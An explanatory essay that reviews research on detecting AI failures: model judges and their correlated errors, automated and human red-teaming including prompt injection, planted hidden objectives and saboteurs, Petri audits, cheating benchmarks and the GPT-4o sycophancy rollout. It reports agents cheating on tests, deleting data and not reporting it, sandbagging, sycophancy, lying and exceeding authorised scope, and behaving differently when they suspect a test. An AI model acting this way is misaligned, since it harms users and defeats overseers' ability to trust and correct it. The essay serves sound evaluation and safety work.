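They then checked samples of the flagged transcripts by hand for three questions and found that GPT-5 had been right in 87%, 94% and 100% of cases. These figures measure validity. The researchers did not measure thoroughness, because finding what GPT-5 had missed in long transcripts takes much more work than checking what it had flagged.

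In *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) looked for TAU-bench tasks in which the benchmark was at fault rather than the agent, such as a task whose answer key requires a cancellation that the airline's written policy forbids. They judged 25 of the 50 tasks to be flawed. Removing those tasks raised the average share of tasks that agents completed in all five attempts from 20.8% to 40.0%. The researchers compared their list of flawed tasks with lists from two language models and from an Amazon team that had checked the same tasks by hand.

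| Reader | Tasks flagged | Thoroughness | Validity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 33 | 0.96 | 0.73 |
| GPT-5 | 35 | 0.92 | 0.66 |
| Amazon's team | 24 | 0.80 | 0.83 |

The models missed less than the second human team did but raised more false alarms. Their lower miss rate partly reflects how many tasks they flagged, since flagging 33 of the 50 tasks at random would still find about 66% of the flawed ones. Kirgis and colleagues also checked the tasks manually after seeing initial automated results, which may have drawn their attention to the faults the models had flagged. Amazon's list doesn't have that problem, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 flagged all 24 tasks on it. Kirgis and colleagues considered four of those tasks sound, so some of the model's "false alarms" may be faults they overlooked.

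Failures are rarer in conversations with a working product than in these tasks, half of which were flawed. Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrongly flagged 9 of the 25 sound tasks, or 36%. If a model with the same error rates read 10,000 of the airline's conversations, 100 of which contained a failure, it would flag 96 real failures and 3,564 harmless conversations. Fewer than 3% of its flags would be right. A narrower question, such as whether the assistant charged a card the customer had not named, should produce far fewer false alarms. The high validity in the earlier study suggests this is achievable.

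A model reading this way answers the questions that someone has thought to ask. Kirgis and colleagues, for example, checked whether agents gave in when a simulated customer pressed for an exception to the rules. GPT-4 Turbo did so about four times as often as Gemini 2.5 Flash, although the two had similar benchmark scores. An airline that hadn't thought to check for this would have learned nothing about it from the same transcripts. Newer models have since replaced GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, so the error rates have probably changed, but someone still has to give a more accurate model the right question.

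### One evaluator, repeated

In the rental-app study, adding human evaluators helped almost as much as it could. Each freelancer found about 18% of the problems, and five together found 57%, close to the 63% (1 − 0.82⁵) expected if their findings were independent.

Running GPT-4 again was much less useful. It missed 36 of the 133 problems the first time, and an independent evaluator of equal skill would have found about 26 of those. But when Zhong and colleagues repeated the evaluation over three months and from two accounts, GPT-4 reported about 94% of the same issues. One repeat found 93 real problems. If real problems recurred at the same rate as other reported issues, about 91 of those had been found the first time and only two were new. The researchers present this stability as a strength. It does help when comparing versions of a product, but it makes repeat runs a poor way to find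 what the first run missed.

Gemini 1.5 Pro and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which have also been superseded, found fewer real problems than GPT-4. They reported no real problem that was missing from the master list, and they added 43 new false alarms.

Repeated runs sometimes differ more. *Catching UX Flaws in Code* (Platt, 2025) had GPT-4o look for usability problems repeatedly, and pairs of runs agreed on 84% of judgements. Kappa was only 0.50, which implies that chance alone would have produced about 68% agreement. Reruns that differ this much could find new problems, although some of the differences will be noise.

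Ratings of transcripts show a similar contrast between people and models. In *Distinct Profiles of Run-to-Run Score Reliability and Expert-Panel Alignment* (2025), experts and models scored simulated counselling conversations. On a scale where 1 means perfect consistency, two of the models reached 0.85 and 0.94 across repeated runs, while agreement between individual experts was only 0.20. Averaging the experts' scores raised their reliability to 0.79. A model that misjudges a conversation the same way every time also gets a high consistency score, and averaging its runs can't correct the mistake.

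### How independent are different models?

Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, measured how much a panel of different models adds. Nine models from seven developers judged whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. The reference answers were the majority choices of 100 people per item. The average correlation between two models' errors was 0.391. The correction for similar test runs applies here too, with models in place of runs:

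Effective votes = *n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)ρ) = 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391) = 2.2

However many models of this kind a team adds, the panel can't be worth more than 1/0.391, or about 2.6, independent votes. Rewording the prompt or making the outputs more random barely changed the number of votes the panel was worth, and asking for step-by-step reasoning lowered it to 1.9. The panel's majority vote was right on 72.0% of items, and the best single model was right on 71.8%. Independent models with the same individual error patterns would have reached about 94%. Simulated panels of ten people were worth 4.0 to 5.8 votes across three datasets, though this comparison may favour people because it measures errors against majority human opinion.

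Other panels also have far fewer effective votes than judges. In *RoPoLL* (2026), correlations among the 13 judges limited the panel to between 1.4 and 2.0 effective votes, depending on the dataset. *SynthAVE* (2026) checked product data with 21 combinations of model and prompt, which amounted to about 2.6 effective votes. That panel still outperformed each of its members, so even two or three effective votes can be useful.

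These studies are about voting, whereas inspectors usually pool their findings. For a pooled list, what matters is how often all the readers miss the same failure. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, give a formula for how often two models both accept the same false claim. It works equally well for missed failures. If the readers miss shares *m*₁ and *m*₂ of the failures, and their misses have correlation ρ, then:

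Both miss = *m*₁*m*₂ + ρ√(*m*₁(1 − *m*₁)*m*₂(1 − *m*₂))

Suppose each reader misses 30% of failures. Two independent readers would both miss 9%. With a correlation of 0.36, the average that Gorbett and colleagues found for models from the same family, they would both miss 16.6%. With 0.26, the average for models from different families, they would both miss 14.5%. If the correlation stays at 0.36 but the second reader misses only 20%, they would both miss 12.6%. In this example, a more accurate second reader helps more than one from another developer.

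Experiments by Gorbett and colleagues support the same conclusion. They tested 15 open models on simple factual claims, using small classifiers that read each model's internal activity. Pairing models from different families reduced the rate of shared errors only from 9.8% to 8.9%, and with a second type of classifier the rate rose from 8.4% to 8.9%. Better models may not solve the problem either. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) compared hundreds of models and found that the more accurate ones had more strongly correlated errors.

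Pooling models' answers can still recover many correct ones that voting loses. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, compared with 90.5% for the best single model, but at least one of the 15 was right on 98.4%. Some of those answers must have been lucky guesses, and on an exam nobody knows which model to believe, but someone inspecting transcripts can check each problem the models flag. Pooling also accumulates false alarms, as it did when Cockton and Woolrych merged their analysts' predictions.

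Gorbett and colleagues also describe a way to catch some shared errors without knowing the right answers. Each model separately judges a claim and its opposite, for example that the assistant followed the refund rules and that it broke them. A model that accepts both must be wrong about one, so two models that do this on the same case share an error. In their tests of written answers, after correcting for the models' tendency to accept claims, the check exposed 30% to 78% of shared errors, depending on the dataset. It can't detect the error when two models consistently approve the same bad refund.

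To find those cases, a person has to read a random sample of the conversations that no model flagged. If 300 of them contain no failure, the rule of three puts the failure rate among the unflagged conversations below about 1%, provided the reader can recognise a bad refund.

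## Do automated red-teamers find more than human ones?

An automated red-teamer is a program or language model that attacks a system, reads the replies and tries again, so it can provoke behaviour that does not appear in existing transcripts. In late 2026, *Value Probes* (2026) described using one model to attack another as the standard approach. Automated attackers now reach a specified goal more often than people do, although the published comparisons overstate the gap. There is much less evidence on whether they also discover kinds of failure that nobody has named, and people still contribute a good deal to finding those.

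### People with scripts and people without

Crucible is a website where people practise attacking language models. In a typical challenge, a player tries to make a chatbot reveal a secret string, then submits the string as proof of success. *The Automation Advantage in AI Red Teaming* (Mulla, Pearce and colleagues, 2025) analysed 400 days of play up to March 2025, in which 1,674 users made 214,271 attempts at 30 challenges. It reported a success rate of 69.5% for automated work and 47.6% for manual work.

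All of one user's attempts at a challenge count as a single unit here, so someone who failed 600 times and then extracted the secret counts as one success. Only 1.97% of individual attempts succeeded.

"Automated" meant that a program sent the prompts, but a person still set up the program and decided what it should try. The study therefore compares people who used scripts with people who didn't. The paper reports that 5.2% of users automated, but this seems to be a share of efforts, where an effort is one user's work on one challenge. At an average of 3.96 challenges per user, there were about 6,630 efforts, and 347 of them, or 5.2%, involved automation.

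Users chose whether to automate, and those who did probably knew more about programming and language models than the average visitor. Anyone who writes a script for a challenge has also already decided to take it seriously. The way Mulla and colleagues sorted sessions further biases the comparison. They first labelled sessions with more than 1,000 requests as automated and those with ten or fewer as manual, then trained a classifier to help sort the rest, and its strongest signal was also the number of requests. A visitor who typed three prompts and left therefore counted as a manual failure. Automation's lead of 22 percentage points is not very large given that automated sessions averaged 472.5 attempts and manual ones 8.0, a 59-fold difference.

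Users' choice of which challenges to automate does not explain automation's higher success rate. They had more reason to write a script when a challenge was hard, which by itself should have lowered the automated success rate. Automation also did better on 25 of the 30 challenges when each was considered separately, although some of these had only one or two users who automated their attacks.

Mulla and colleagues found that users who only automated succeeded in 76.9% of 160 efforts, while users who mixed scripts and manual work succeeded in 63.1% of 187. These rates don't support their recommendation to combine human creativity with automation. However, the mixed efforts could have been harder cases, because many may have come from people who failed by hand and then wrote a script.

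Manual work was sometimes faster, particularly on challenges that called for a creative idea. The median time to a solution was 1.5 minutes by hand and 11.6 minutes with automation. This comparison may be skewed, because someone who can solve a challenge in two minutes has no reason to write a program for it. The paper's timings also conflict. It reports that manual solutions were 5.2 times faster, but these medians give a ratio of 7.7. It also gives a typical manual solving time for one challenge that, according to its table, nobody solved by hand.

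Dreadnode, the security firm that runs Crucible and employs the people who wrote the study, has since built an AI agent for red teaming, so it has a commercial interest in the study's conclusion that too few people automate. Scripts almost certainly help when 98% of attempts fail, because they let people keep trying with little effort. To measure how much they help, researchers would have to randomly assign similar people to work with or without them.

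### GPT-Red against human contestants

OpenAI's *GPT‑Red* (2026) reports a far larger gap, this time with a language model as the attacker. GPT-Red mainly looks for prompt injections, which are instructions that an outsider plants in material an AI system reads, such as an email or web page, hoping the system will obey them. On a replica of a public contest, it succeeded in 84% of scenarios, compared with 13% for human red-teamers.

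*GPT-Red* (Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues, 2026) describes how OpenAI trained its automated red-teamer. The attacker practises against a group of defending models that train alongside it. In each round it receives a scenario and a goal, such as making an agent leak a file, and it can test drafts on the defender before submitting a final attack. Automated checks reject attacks that break the rules, for example by changing something a real outsider could not reach. The attacker earns a reward if the defender does the forbidden thing, and the defender earns one for resisting and completing its original task. As the defenders improve, old attacks stop working and the attacker has to find new ones.

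*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports on the original contest, in which 464 people competing for a share of $40,000 made about 272,000 attempts against 13 models in 41 scenarios. OpenAI's test of GPT-Red reused the scenarios, the goals and one of the target models, GPT-5.1, but other conditions differed. None of the scenarios had appeared in GPT-Red's training.

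| | Contestants | GPT-Red |
|---|---|---|
| Target | 13 models under random names, one of them GPT-5.1 | GPT-5.1 alone |
| Feedback on drafts | The target's replies, and a verdict on request | The target's replies, AI judges' verdicts and often word probabilities |
| Preparation | Each person's own experience | A training run on the scale of those for OpenAI's main models |
| Limit on effort | Part of a three-week contest, because GPT-5.1 joined late | A limited number of queries |

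The human figure of 13% is hard to interpret because success per scenario depends on how many people's attempts are pooled. Contestants succeeded on 8.5% of their attempts against Gemini 2.5 Pro, but at least one of them succeeded in every one of the 37 scenarios that counted. Claude Opus 4.5 had the lowest success rate per attempt, at 0.5%, yet at least one contestant succeeded against it in 13 of the 37 scenarios, or 35%. Since no model had a lower share than that, 13% can't be the share of scenarios in which anyone beat GPT-5.1. Wallace and colleagues call the human result an average attack success rate, which suggests that it is the chance of a single human attack working. GPT-Red's 84% comes from a search that could test many drafts in each scenario.

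In the same experiment, GPT-5.5, which lacks GPT-Red's special training, did about as well as the humans when it had to write one attack without testing any drafts. It did much better when it could test them. GPT-Red did better still, even when both models used the same number of queries. Its lead over people therefore comes partly from repeated testing and partly from training.

Repeated testing helps partly because an attacker can learn from earlier attempts. In a separate experiment, Wallace and colleagues gave an attacker without this training a fixed number of queries, to use either as independent attempts or in sequence with every earlier reply visible. The attacker succeeded more often when it refined its attack in sequence, and this advantage grew with the number of queries. The formula for independent test runs would underestimate such an attacker's chance of success, which rises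 as it learns.

An average is also a poor guide to the best contestants. The 50 busiest people accounted for about 88% of the activity. Dziemian and colleagues found five groups of nearly identical attacks that worked across several scenarios, and four of the groups were each the work of one person. The most successful group worked in 21 scenarios and on nine models. Gray and Salzman worried that one exceptional person can distort a comparison of methods, but a company that wants to find failures would want to hire that person. GPT-Red has beaten the average human attack, but its lead would probably shrink against the best few contestants if they could concentrate on GPT-5.1 and test as many drafts as GPT-Red does.

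OpenAI then used GPT-Red's attacks to train GPT-5.6. On the replica of the contest, fewer than 4% of GPT-Red's attempts against the new model succeeded. This rate isn't directly comparable with the earlier 84%, which was a share of scenarios rather than attempts. GPT-5.6 also resisted all the human attacks saved from the contest. Both results are encouraging, but GPT-5.6 had been trained on GPT-Red's attacks, and people had written the saved attacks for older models. A new attacker who can adapt to GPT-5.6 would be a harder test.

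### Reaching a goal and discovering a category

Every Crucible challenge and contest scenario had a goal set in advance, and a player who noticed any other fault would have scored nothing for it. The success rates therefore measure how well attackers reach a specified goal, not whether they can discover new kinds of failure.

An airline that fears unauthorised refunds can give an automated attacker the goal of obtaining them, then count its successes. But if the airline's assistant quotes an outdated cancellation policy to customers who write in Portuguese, nobody can make finding that failure a goal until someone suspects it. Red-teamers found this sort of failure when they noticed GPT-4o imitating a user's voice.

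Automated attackers used to be weak even at finding new routes to known goals. OpenAI's *Advancing red teaming with people and AI* (2024) says that automated attackers often repeated known strategies or produced new ones that didn't work. To address this, OpenAI had a language model generate varied goals and rewarded the attacker for differing from its past attempts.

Automated red-teamers still tended to repeat attacks in 2026. In preliminary experiments by Wallace and colleagues, attackers trained against a single defender often settled on a narrow set of attacks. Training against many defenders, each robust to different attacks, encouraged the attacker to look for each one's weakness. After an early run against nine models, attacks that worked on one often failed on the others.

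An early version of GPT-Red found what OpenAI calls a novel class of attack, which is the company's best evidence that GPT-Red can find original attacks. Attacks of this class succeeded more than 95% of the time against GPT-5.1 and less than 10% of the time against GPT-5.6. Wallace and colleagues say that other researchers discovered the same class at about the same time.

Human contestants also used an attack much like the one GPT-Red discovered. Dziemian and colleagues sorted the human attacks into 27 strategies with the help of language models, and the strategy with the highest success rate has the same name and much the same description as GPT-Red's discovery. Contestants tried it 13,878 times and succeeded in 4.3% of attempts. The two attacks are not identical, because contestants planted theirs in documents and web pages, whereas OpenAI's claim concerns attacks in the conversation itself.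 GPT-Red's discovery still shows that a model can find an effective type of attack without someone choosing it, which counts against the 2024 description, but it doesn't show that the model found it before people did.

A new class of attack is also different from a new kind of failure. When the attack works, the system obeys instructions it should have ignored, which is the failure OpenAI had already told GPT-Red to look for.

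Wallace and colleagues warn that their result does not mean GPT-Red is better than people in general, since humans may find scenarios or classes of attack that it misses. It has had less training with images, long conversations and attempts to obtain prohibited content. OpenAI says it will continue human and third-party red teaming alongside GPT-Red.

Raja Sekhar Rao Dheekonda, who co-wrote the paper on Dreadnode's agent, takes a similar view in Help Net Security's *AI red teaming agents change how LLMs get tested*. He thinks skilled people still do better when an attack depends heavily on context or when the system is a new type with little history of attacks. One operator used the agent to run 674 attacks on a Meta model in about three hours, but nobody had formally compared it with expert humans.

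Developers also still pay for human attackers. According to the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), the contest that GPT-Red did so well on had run six times by August 2026, and Beam's developer was sponsoring another public competition, lasting three weeks, with other leading developers.

### Searching for a planted flaw

Planting a flaw in a model can test whether investigators are able to discover it, as long as nobody tells them what to look for. Marks and colleagues at Anthropic ran such a test with human teams in 2025. They trained a model to pursue a hidden objective, which was to exploit known biases in the system that scored its answers, and not to reveal it. Sheshadri and colleagues report that three of the four teams identified the objective. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) adds that the successful teams relied heavily on samples of the training data,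 and that the team without those samples failed.

In July 2025, Anthropic gave the same game to an AI agent that could chat with the model, search its training data and use tools for examining its internal activity (*Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents*).

| Investigator | Access to training data | Identified the hidden objective |
|---|---|---|
| Three human teams | Yes | 3 of 3 |
| One human team | No | 0 of 1 |
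| One agent run | Yes | 13% of runs |
| Many agent runs, with pooled findings | Yes | 42% of pooled investigations |

People did better here, but with only four teams, their three successes are compatible with a true success rate anywhere from about 20% to 99%. A team of researchers also does far more work than one agent run. But the agent had an unfair advantage, because Anthropic developed and tested it on the same game.

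Anthropic's success rate rose from 13% for a single run to 42% when it pooled many runs, a smaller gain than it might have been. If runs were independent, just four would contain at least one right answer 43% of the time (1 − 0.87⁴). Single agents tended to fixate on their early hypotheses, so many runs may have made the same mistake. The agent that combined their findings also had to recognise the right answer among the wrong ones.

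Anthropic built another agent that writes a test for a behaviour a researcher has already described. In 88% of runs, the test correctly distinguished models with the planted behaviour from models without it. The 88% and the 13% come from different tasks and models, so the size of the difference means little, but its direction fits the results from attacks, where automated methods also do best once someone has specified what to look for.

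A third agent held hundreds of conversations in search of anything worrying. It uncovered 7 of 10 planted behaviours, but a person had to review the many suspicious transcripts it produced. Anthropic says this agent also found real oddities in Claude Opus 4, including a tendency to drift into expressions of spiritual bliss, which hardly anyone would have listed as a risk beforehand.

People also do badly in some games. Sheshadri and colleagues mention one by Taylor and colleagues (2025) in which some models deliberately underperformed on tests, and human investigators who could only send inputs and read outputs failed to identify them. Access to the model's training data or internal workings may matter as much as whether the investigator is a person.

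### Petri and the people who read its reports

In October 2025, Anthropic released Petri, an open-source tool for automated auditing. A researcher writes a "seed instruction", a short description of a situation or behaviour to explore. An auditor model plans a test and holds a long conversation with the target model, simulating the users and the results of any tools the target calls. A judge model then scores the transcript for behaviours such as deception and flattery, and researchers read the most worrying transcripts.

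The first release of Petri tested 14 models with 111 seed instructions. Anthropic's *Petri 2.0* (2026) added 70 more. Two auditor models each used all 181 seeds once, so each target produced 362 transcripts. Mitchell (2026), in *Anthropic hands Petri AI test tool to Meridian Labs*, reports that Anthropic has used Petri in assessing every Claude model since Claude Sonnet 4.5, and that an independent nonprofit took over the tool's development in May 2026.

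Petri automates most of the work between having an idea and reading the results, but the ideas still come largely from people. The Petri team says it spends most of its time brainstorming possible behaviours and situations, drawing on real incidents, other research and conversations with colleagues. An auditor model can go beyond its seed instructions and find something else, but it will probably produce few conversations in Portuguese if the team never thinks of customers who write in it.

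Sheshadri and colleagues showed how much the seeds matter. Their agent's success rate fell from 35.5% with chat alone to 30.9% with access to Petri's findings. The default seeds mostly concerned high-stakes sabotage, while the planted behaviours were more varied. Petri's findings raised successes from 17 to 41 of 64 runs on models that gave in to users who were wrong, but lowered them from 60 to 37 on models that withheld information to protect animals. Agents that read Petri's summaries questioned the model about a third as often, and half of them used those questions to test Petri's hypotheses, such as a desire for self-preservation.

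One planted behaviour was to become drastically more cheerful as a conversation went on. Petri's summaries described the rising enthusiasm directly, but the agents interpreted it as sycophancy, a known tendency to please the user. Sheshadri and colleagues concluded that checking a hypothesis is easy compared with coming up with the right one. Their investigator was Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model that newer models have surpassed, so current agents may make this mistake less often.

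An automated auditor can also reveal that it is running a test. Many capable models recognise tests and may behave better in them than in real use. Petri 2.0 uses seeds rewritten to be more realistic and adds a filter that makes the auditor redo implausible messages. Among Claude models, the two changes together produced a median drop of 47% in the rate at which models showed awareness of being tested. They also made opportunities for misconduct less obvious, and some models apparently overlooked them, so a lower rate of misconduct could mean that a model did not notice the opportunity.

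Anthropic has since introduced an add-on that runs the tests with a model's real instructions and the real software around it. Realism also depends on the auditor. In one comparison in *Audit tools of the trade* (2026), judges rated the realism of scenarios that GPT-5.6 and Grok had created for the same target. When the auditors worked from a real codebase, GPT-5.6's scenarios averaged 8.5 and Grok's averaged 7.4. Without the codebase, Grok's average was slightly higher, at 7.8.

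*Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur* (Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues, 2026) describes a blind trial at Anthropic that is the clearest test of what a person adds to an automated audit. The researchers trained three models to sabotage the company's work, for instance by deleting data or breaking code, and prepared two harmless models for comparison. The automated auditor, Petri, produced about 2,100 transcripts from about 700 seeds. A researcher who does the same job in real audits then had two hours to decide which models were saboteurs.

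The researcher classified all five correctly. The automated auditor's report and average scores exposed only one of the three saboteurs. It had provoked sabotage in the other two, and its summaries of individual transcripts had almost always flagged this, but the software left the evidence out when it condensed thousands of transcripts into one report. The researcher found it by reading the transcripts with the highest scores for worrying or bizarre behaviour. He needed the automated scores because reading every transcript in two hours would have left him about three seconds for each.

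The test was harder for the automated auditor than a normal audit would have been, because even the two harmless models misbehaved more than Anthropic's released models do. If the comparison had been with the released Claude Sonnet 4.5, all three saboteurs would have been identifiable from their average scores alone. The test was easy in another way, because the researchers had not trained the saboteurs to hide, and one stated in its visible reasoning that its goal was to sabotage Anthropic. If the models had made only small, deniable mistakes, a person skimming the highest-scoring transcripts would have had much less evidence.

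## What do automated evaluations and A/B tests miss?

An automated auditor such as Petri improvises, so no two models go through quite the same conversation. A fixed set of test inputs can't adapt in this way, but every model gets the same tasks, so developers can compare results across versions. An A/B test allows a similar comparison between two versions of a live product. Fixed tests and A/B tests both work well for failures that someone has already decided to measure.

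Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which the security company launched in December 2026, includes, for example, a benchmark that measures how often AI agents cheat on ordinary tasks, such as by tampering with the software that scores them. It covers 20 models and 25 scenarios, and the company keeps the scenarios private to keep them out of training data. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes an agent that was told to free up space in shared storage. The agent deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was still using, then finished without filing a report.

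| Model | Runs in which the agent cheated |
|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 8.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 14.1% |
| Grok 4.7 | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.8% |

Gray Swan repeated each variant of a scenario five times, enough to expose large differences between models but not small ones. The confidence interval for Claude Opus 5.5's cheating rate runs from 1.2% to 7.8%. The model clearly cheats less than Grok 4.7, but its lead over Gemini 4 Neon may be due to chance. An expert who spent an afternoon with each model would probably see several of them cheat, but couldn't tell a 4% rate from a 14% rate. The ranking also applies only to cheating. Google's newest models were among the best at resisting prompt injection, though they trailed OpenAI's and Anthropic's on this cheating benchmark.

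Repeating the same test on each version can also reveal that a new version has got worse. OpenAI planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October 2026. *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps* (Gangwar, 2026) reports that the company expected it to be much better than GPT-6 Astra at working without human help. In late September OpenAI confirmed that it would not release the model, which "didn't quite meet the bar" for safety, according to *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'* (Ray, 2026). *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor'* (Kanchwala, 2026) adds that it did worse than its predecessor on two evaluations, one about staying within its authorised scope and one about reporting what it had done. People trying out such a capable model might well have noticed only the improvement. Because OpenAI kept it from customers, nobody will learn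 how much trouble it would have caused them, so we can't say whether the tests caught a real problem or raised a false alarm.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI's checks had failed to stop an earlier update that made GPT-4o, then a model used in ChatGPT, noticeably sycophantic. The updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes what the company had tested and why it launched the update anyway.

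| Check | What it covered | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Offline (automated) evaluations | Mathematics, coding, chat, personality and general usefulness | Generally good |
| Safety evaluations | Mostly harm by malicious users, plus high-stakes topics such as suicide | Did not block the launch |
| A/B test | Thumbs up or down, side-by-side preferences and usage, for a small number of users | Users seemed to like it |
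| Expert testers | Open-ended conversations with the model | Some thought its behaviour "felt" slightly off |

None of the launch evaluations tracked sycophancy, although OpenAI staff had discussed the risk for some time and the company's published rules for its models discouraged it. Researchers at the company were studying related problems, such as emotional reliance, but their work was not yet part of the launch process. The expert testers came closest to finding the fault. Some worried about a change in the model's tone and style, but nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy.

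OpenAI then had to decide whether a few people's impressions were enough reason to withhold an update with good test results. It launched the update because the users who had tried it responded well. The rollout ran from Thursday 24 April to the next day. By Sunday, user feedback and internal monitoring had made clear the problem that the earlier checks missed, but ChatGPT's users had already been exposed to it for two days. OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions that night to reduce the harm, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

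OpenAI then changed its launch rules. It had used evaluations of deception and hallucination more to track progress than to block launches. It now committed to treating such problems, and personality faults, as reasons to stop a launch, even if the evidence is only qualitative and the A/B results look good. It also began adding sycophancy evaluations to the launch process and proposed an optional "alpha" phase in which volunteers give direct feedback on a model before release. The decision on GPT-6.1 Astra is consistent with these rules, since both reported evaluations concerned the model's own behaviour. By September 2026, OpenAI also had an alignment evaluation that could block even internal use of a model.

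### How much was the testers' unease worth?

In *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*, a commentary that shares its title with OpenAI's account, Willison (2025) considers the company's biggest mistake to be overruling its testers on the basis of evaluations and A/B tests. OpenAI also calls the launch "the wrong call".

*Sycophancy and the art of the model* (Lambert, 2025) helps explain the decision. New models often seem strange, and it can be very hard to say what is wrong with one. Lambert estimates that OpenAI had hundreds of signals to check before release, and the measurable ones looked strong. Researchers are used to trusting measurements over gut feeling, and having so many makes it easy to believe they cover everything important.

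The value of the testers' unease as a warning depends on how often they felt uneasy about updates that turned out fine, which OpenAI's account doesn't include. Suppose one update in ten has a serious behavioural fault, and testers express unease about 80% of the faulty updates and 30% of the sound ones. With these invented figures, an update that makes testers uneasy has a 0.08/(0.08 + 0.27), or 23%, chance of a serious fault, up from 10% for any update. If testers felt uneasy about 70% of sound updates, the chance would be only 11%.

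A 23% chance easily justifies a few more days of checking, even if it may not justify cancelling an update. OpenAI presents its choice as launching or withholding the update, which leaves out the option of measuring the problem behind the vague complaint. Staff already knew that sycophancy was a risk, so they could have sent both versions a few hundred messages in which someone describes a reckless plan or an unfounded grievance, then counted how often each version agreed. A large difference would have been much harder to dismiss than the original complaint.

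The case is weaker evidence for expert inspection than it first appears. The strict matching rule that John and Mashyna used for interfaces would say that testers who noticed only a change of tone missed the failure, though a looser rule would count that as a hit. A selection effect also weakens the evidence, because a launch that went well despite testers' doubts would probably not have led to a public post-mortem.

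### Why good scores can mislead

The launch process included no sycophancy test, which was the most direct cause of the mistake. Developers often write a test only after a failure has appeared. OpenAI started adding sycophancy evaluations after the rollback, and it built its check for unauthorised voices after red-teamers heard GPT-4o imitate one. Gray Swan's tracker now has a sycophancy benchmark too, but the next unfamiliar failure will not have one. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) warns that observing no failures does not establish that a model is reliable in other settings.

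A test can also count a failure as a success. In *Every Model Cheats*, Kouremetis (2026) had 22 models attempt 23 cybersecurity tasks and audited every transcript. The models passed 41.5% of the time, but 37.1% of those passes involved cheating, such as searching the internet for published solutions. They passed without cheating only 26.1% of the time.

Earlier audits had found much less cheating. Kouremetis cites one by NIST that found it in 0.3% of logs from Cybench, a set of cybersecurity tasks. Part of the gap may come from newer models and from counting all logs instead of only successful ones. NIST had people confirm each case of successful cheating that its software detected, but cautioned that the software could have missed others.

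In Kouremetis's study, increasingly strong warnings against cheating reduced its rate from 33.0% to 8.5%, but some of the remaining cheating shifted from web searches to probing the test's own infrastructure. An evaluation that checked only for web searches would have overestimated the improvement. *Documented AI Agent Incidents* lists 44 cases in which agents acted clearly against their users' intentions, and 25 involved both overreach and deception. A grader that relies on an agent's own report could easily pass such a run.

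The approval ratings in the GPT-4o case had a different fault, which was that the A/B test judged the update partly by the same kind of rating used to train it. The update had added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to the training signals. OpenAI believes that its changes together weakened the main signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check. A model that has learned to win approval by agreeing with people can do well in such a test because it agrees with them. Testing with twice as many users would have made the result more precise without correcting this bias.

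Lambert quotes the AI researcher John Schulman, who thinks sycophancy probably results when the same person writes the prompt and rates the answer. Ratings from people with no stake in the conversation would therefore be a useful check, especially if the company didn't train on them.

Average scores can also hide where a model fails. Gray Swan's cheating score is the mean over 25 scenarios, so a model that always cheats in one scenario and never in the others would score 4%, the same as a model that cheats in 4% of runs in every scenario. The first model would be a bad choice for a customer whose work resembles the one bad scenario. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) found a similar pattern on another benchmark, where Claude Fable 5.2 hardly ever cheated in most environments but cheated substantially in two, for an average of about 10%. Gray Swan publishes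 its results for each environment, so customers can check for this.

In an A/B test, the people an update harms may be too few to change the average much. Suppose approval rises from 60% to 62% among 99% of users and falls to 20% among the other 1%. Overall approval still rises, to 61.6%. If the harmed users enjoy having their anger or suspicions confirmed, their approval won't fall.

Test inputs can also fall behind the way people use a product. OpenAI admits that it had not made deeply personal advice a primary focus, although people were using ChatGPT for it much more than they had a year earlier. Lambert points out that the memory feature makes testing harder still, because ChatGPT may behave differently for each user and no set of invented users can cover all the combinations. A short A/B test includes real users, but finding a harm that takes months to develop requires longer studies.

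### Models that suspect a test

A model may also behave differently when it detects that it is being tested. AIAIAI.FYI's *OpenAI says newer models increasingly detect safety tests and adapt their answers* (2026) reports that OpenAI's newer models can often detect tests and may then give the answers evaluators expect. Inconsistent data or unrealistic responses from simulated software can reveal that a task is a test.

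The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2. According to AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), in 96% of cases the model considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation, though doing so doesn't necessarily change what a model does.

*Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) discusses an Anthropic measure that comes closer to this question. An investigator reviews each transcript of an automated audit, using tools for examining the model's internal activity. A judge then scores, from 1 to 10, how far the model treated the situation as a test and let this shape a substantive choice. A score of 6 or more means the evidence connects the suspicion to a concrete choice. Mythos 5.2 reached this level in 43% of transcripts, compared with 32% to 36% for three earlier models. cheema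 objects that the score doesn't measure whether the model behaved better or worse as a result, or by how much.

Running the same task with and without a sign that it is a test can show whether a model behaves differently when it is told it is being tested. In peralice's experiment, models faced a task designed to tempt them into a forbidden shortcut. Adding one line to tell the model that the environment was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour cut Fable 5.2's cheating rate from 34% to 7%. The rate for its predecessor, Fable 5.1, barely changed, going from 57% to 53%.

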